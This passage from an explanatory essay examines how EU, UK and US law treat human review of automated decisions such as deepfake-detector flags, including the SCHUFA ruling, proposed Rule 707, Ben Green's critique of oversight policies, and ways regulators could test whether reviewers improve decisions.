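The EU's Court of Justice extended the article further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, which calculates the probability that a person will repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could deny having made a decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated.

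A detector vendor could be in a similar position. If a bank refused nearly everyone whose video scored above 0.7, a court might treat the vendor's scoring as the decision, even if a bank employee confirmed each refusal. The ruling concerned credit scores, so applying it to detectors is plausible but untested. At the invented desk, where the usual reviewer overrides 72% of flags, the score would be much less decisive.

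A court would need more evidence than a high rate of agreement to fault reviewers for relying on a detector, because careful reviewers would also agree with a very accurate detector almost every time.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the same court held that a person subject to such a decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. A bank worried that an explanation would help fraudsters evade its checks may need a similar arrangement.

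### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

In February 2026, the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful has to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning automated processing that evaluates a person.

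The new wording makes explicit that a reviewer's presence alone is not enough, but the Act also allows more automation than before. An organisation can generally make significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. A bank that matches an applicant's face to a passport could fall under those limits, even if checking the video for manipulation alone would not.

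"Meaningful" remains vague, though the government can make regulations specifying when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful. If it required reviewers to spend at least two minutes on each flagged video, for example, an inspector could easily check compliance, but a reviewer could comply by leaving the video running without watching it.

### Disputed evidence in American courts

In the United States, the federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has considered, as separate problems, evidence that is openly machine-generated, such as a detector's score, and evidence that one party says is fake.

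Proposed Rule 707 addresses the first problem. It would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness and the same evidence from a person would count as expert opinion. The judge could admit such evidence only if it met the standards for expert testimony. The party would have to show that the output rested on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The committee took public comments on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026. The rule was not in force in December 2026, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

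The committee drafted an addition to Rule 901, the rule on authenticating evidence, to deal with suspected fakes, but chose not to release it for comment. At present, the party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what the party claims. Under the draft, an opponent who alleged AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The party offering the video would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

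The first step is meant to stop lawyers from challenging every inconvenient recording as a deepfake. A detector's flag alone might not be enough to meet it. With the error rates of the desk's detector, a flag multiplies the odds of manipulation by 18. That makes fabrication more likely than not only if more than 1 in 19 comparable exhibits (about 5.3%) are fabricated. Nobody knows that share for contested court exhibits, so an expert who reported the score as a probability of fabrication would be guessing.

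### Green's case against requiring oversight

The laws described so far mostly assume that a capable person will make automated decisions safer. Ben Green disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 policies. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. These policies rely on people to catch and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
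2. The evidence suggests that people are unable to do this reliably.
3. Requiring oversight therefore creates a false sense of security, which helps governments to justify using flawed or controversial algorithms.
4. It also lets agencies and vendors shift the blame for harm onto the people who operate the system.
5. Governments should therefore not accept human oversight as a safeguard without evidence that it works.

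Green's second premise is too strong for flag review if it means that people can never do the job. People who saw an AI system's output usually did better than people working alone, and university analysts knew things about their own network that the AI companion did not. But a regulator can't assume from these studies that reviewers will improve on a good detector. The studies better support a weaker premise, that people often fail at this and nobody can tell in advance whether they will, which is enough for Green's conclusion.

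How well the third premise holds depends on which law applies. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, adding a person with real influence takes a decision outside the restriction on solely automated decisions, even if that person makes it less accurate. This gives an organisation a direct reason to use a reviewer as cover. But under the AI Act, a high-risk system is still high-risk after a reviewer is added, and the duties on accuracy and risk management still apply. The reviewer's presence might still reassure officials too easily, but showing that would require evidence about how they choose systems.

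Article 26 places its duties on the deployer, not on the employee who reviews a match, but the employee can still be blamed for a mistake. If an innocent person is arrested, the log will contain the employee's name and probably not the name of the manager who set the threshold or allowed 30 seconds per case.

One reply to Green is that people should be able to contest a decision with someone who can listen to them. An honest applicant may have an explanation that no detector is designed to take into account, such as facial surgery since the passport photograph was taken. This is a good reason for human appeals, but not for requiring a reviewer for every flag. The complaints rule in the Digital Services Act meets this need better than a compulsory sign-off does.

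Another reply is that somebody must be responsible. Green could agree but ask why it should be the reviewer, who may be unable to change the detector, the threshold or the workload. It is easier to justify holding responsible whoever controls those things, and naming a reviewer can make it harder to find out who does.

The most persuasive reason to keep people involved is that they can stop the system. Suppose an update to the bank's app doubles the rate at which the detector flags genuine videos, from 5% to 10%, so that monthly flags rise from 585 to 1,080. A manager could notice this and switch the detector off without being able to recognise a deepfake. Green's evidence is mainly about people judging individual cases, so it is only weak evidence against this kind of oversight. However, a manager watching the number of flags would not notice a slow increase in missed deepfakes, because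 those produce no flags.

Green's alternative is *institutional oversight*. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

For a detector used by police, this would mean testing officers and software together on realistic exhibits, and repeating the test as generators change. The police agency could publish the overall error rates and give the details only to an independent assessor, to avoid helping people who make fakes.

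### Who could test whether oversight works

The laws differ in what they ask of the person and in who is in a position to check it.

| Rule | What it requires | Presence or effectiveness | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can understand, question and override the system | Effectiveness | The provider, then a national authority |
| AI Act, two-person check | Two competent people separately confirm a match | Presence, plus competence | A national authority |
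| AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers have competence, training, authority and support | Conditions for effectiveness | A national authority |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints | Presence, plus competence | Regulators, and outside auditors for the largest platforms |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person has real influence, unless an exception applies | Influence | Data protection authorities and courts |
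| UK Act of 2025 | Human involvement is meaningful, or safeguards apply | Influence | The data protection regulator and courts |
| Proposed US Rule 707 | The software's output is reliable | Effectiveness of the software only | The trial judge |

A reviewer can have a great deal of influence and still make decisions worse, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether to override each flag. Of the rules in force or awaiting application, only Article 14 of the AI Act comes close to requiring that human involvement improve decisions.

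Bauer argues that a regulator will find it difficult to enforce this. Article 14 concerns what a person is able to do, whereas an inspector can usually see only that someone was assigned and trained. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, suggests that a contract could supply the missing evidence. A company selling expert review would promise to pay if its reviewers failed, which is a cheaper promise for a company with good reviewers. To compensate the client in full on average, the promised payment *L* must satisfy

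*L* ≥ *v* / θ,

where *v* is the client's loss and θ is the chance of proving that a failure occurred. If the client can prove only one failure in four, the payment has to be four times the loss. Courts may refuse to enforce so large a sum, and Bauer knows of none that has accepted keeping skilled people available as a reason to do so. The method is also poorly suited to manipulation, where many misses never come to light and the people harmed by false alarms are usually not parties to the contract.

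An inspector could measure reviewers' ability directly, rather than rely on paperwork, by giving them items already known to be genuine or manipulated. The AI Act does not expressly require such a test. Providers of police evidence tools assess their own compliance before selling the systems, with no outside body involved. A data protection authority or a similarly independent body then supervises the market.

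Before first using such a tool, a public body must also assess its effect on fundamental rights. The assessment must describe how human oversight will work, which is close to the first stage of Green's proposal, but it need not include test results. The Act is further from the public review he wants, because it requires law-enforcement systems to be registered in a non-public part of the EU database.

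The supervising authority seems best suited to request test results, because the provider has a product to sell and the police force has already chosen that product. The authority could test how well the force's own officers tell genuine exhibits from manipulated ones with and without the detector, using fakes the provider has not seen.
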